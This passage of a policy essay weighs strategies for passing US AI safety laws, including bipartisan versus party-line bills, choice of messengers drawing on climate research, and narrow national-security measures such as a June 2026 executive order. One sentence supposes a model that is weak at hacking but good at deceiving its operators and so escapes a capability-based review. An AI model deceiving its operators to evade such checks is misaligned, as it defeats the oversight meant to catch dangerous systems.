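The choice between a weaker bipartisan law and a stronger Democratic one depends partly on when the danger comes. In an example with invented numbers, the bipartisan law gives 40 percent as much protection as the Democratic one, takes effect at the start of 2028 and lasts ten years. The Democratic law takes effect in 2029, after a change of president, and lasts four years until Republicans repeal it or stop enforcing it.

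| | Protection per year | Years in force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan law | 0.4 | 10 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Democratic law | 1.0 | 4 | 1.0 × 4 = 4 |

The totals are equal, but the laws protect people at different times. Someone who expects the most dangerous models in 2028 should prefer the weak law that exists by then, and someone who expects them in 2030 should prefer the strong one. Someone who thinks half-measures are useless would rate the bipartisan law much lower than 0.4. The sum also leaves out the chance of passing either law. Democrats might lose in 2028, and even if they won, they would probably need to abolish the filibuster to pass a strong law alone. A future Republican majority could then repeal it just as easily.

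Preemption makes the bargain harder to judge, because a bad preemption clause in a bipartisan bill would be as durable as the rest of the bill. Advocates who support a bipartisan bill for its durability should look first at what it does to the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### How advocates disagree about strategy

The simplest proposal is to give each party its own message. The joint statements of 2025 and 2026 show that people with different reasons will sign the same demands, but the large study of climate messages suggests that advocates would gain little from elaborate tailoring. If a group told conservatives one thing and progressives another, reporters would also eventually ask it to explain the difference.

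Choosing the right messenger looks more promising. Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found in *Correcting Misinformation about Climate Change* (2018) that Republican speakers were the most effective at correcting Republicans' false beliefs about the climate. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested the idea outside surveys in *Shifting Republican Views on Climate Change through Targeted Advertising* (2021). For a month, they showed Republicans in two competitive congressional districts online videos by a retired Air Force general, an evangelical climate scientist and Inglis. Republicans' acceptance that climate change is happening and caused by people rose several points compared with places that did not get the videos.

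A gain of a few points from a month of advertising is a good result, but nobody knows how long it lasted, and no president was arguing against the campaign at the same time. The messengers also take a risk. Inglis made his videos after losing his seat, and conservative outlets have already disowned Humans First. Generals, pastors and retired officials can speak more freely than a senator who faces a primary, so advocates may do better to recruit them first, which could make it safer for the senator to speak.

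A related approach is to pursue narrow bills on national security. Trump's June 2026 order is the best evidence that this works with his administration. PPC Land reports that nearly all of the order's provisions concern cyberdefense or the review of frontier models. The Kigali vote also supports a narrow approach, since Republicans who would never have supported a broad climate bill accepted a treaty about particular gases. In the states, AI bills lost Republican votes when they included provisions on racial bias. Some advocates therefore want to stay on good terms with people who work on bias and discrimination without joining their movement.

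The June order illustrates the drawbacks of a narrow policy. According to PPC Land's summary, a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities determines whether the review covers it, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its operators might never qualify. The security agencies do much of this work in secret, so outside researchers can't check it. Companies that decline to take part face no penalty, though a narrow law could fix that by making tests mandatory. The law could later expand to cover loss of control, as long as its supporters don't treat the first version as final.

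The remaining option is to accept that AI safety will be a Democratic cause. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together already work toward this. Their supporters can argue that parties are coalitions, and that a movement with few votes of its own gains more by joining one party than by staying independent of both.

Becoming a loyal part of the Democratic coalition makes the most sense as a strategy in states that Democrats control and for the period after 2028. It is poorly suited to the next two years in Congress, where it would win no Democratic votes that a good bill couldn't get anyway and would make Republican votes harder to get. It would also risk the backlash predicted by Merkley and Stecula's theory among Republican voters, who still mostly support safety rules.

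Different groups should, to some extent, follow different strategies. A group that lobbies for a strict law in Albany doesn't need the same allies as one that briefs Republican senators on bioweapons. But each group's actions affect the others. Republican senators know which organizations paid for advertisements against their colleagues in 2026, and a bill in 2027 will need at least four of their votes.
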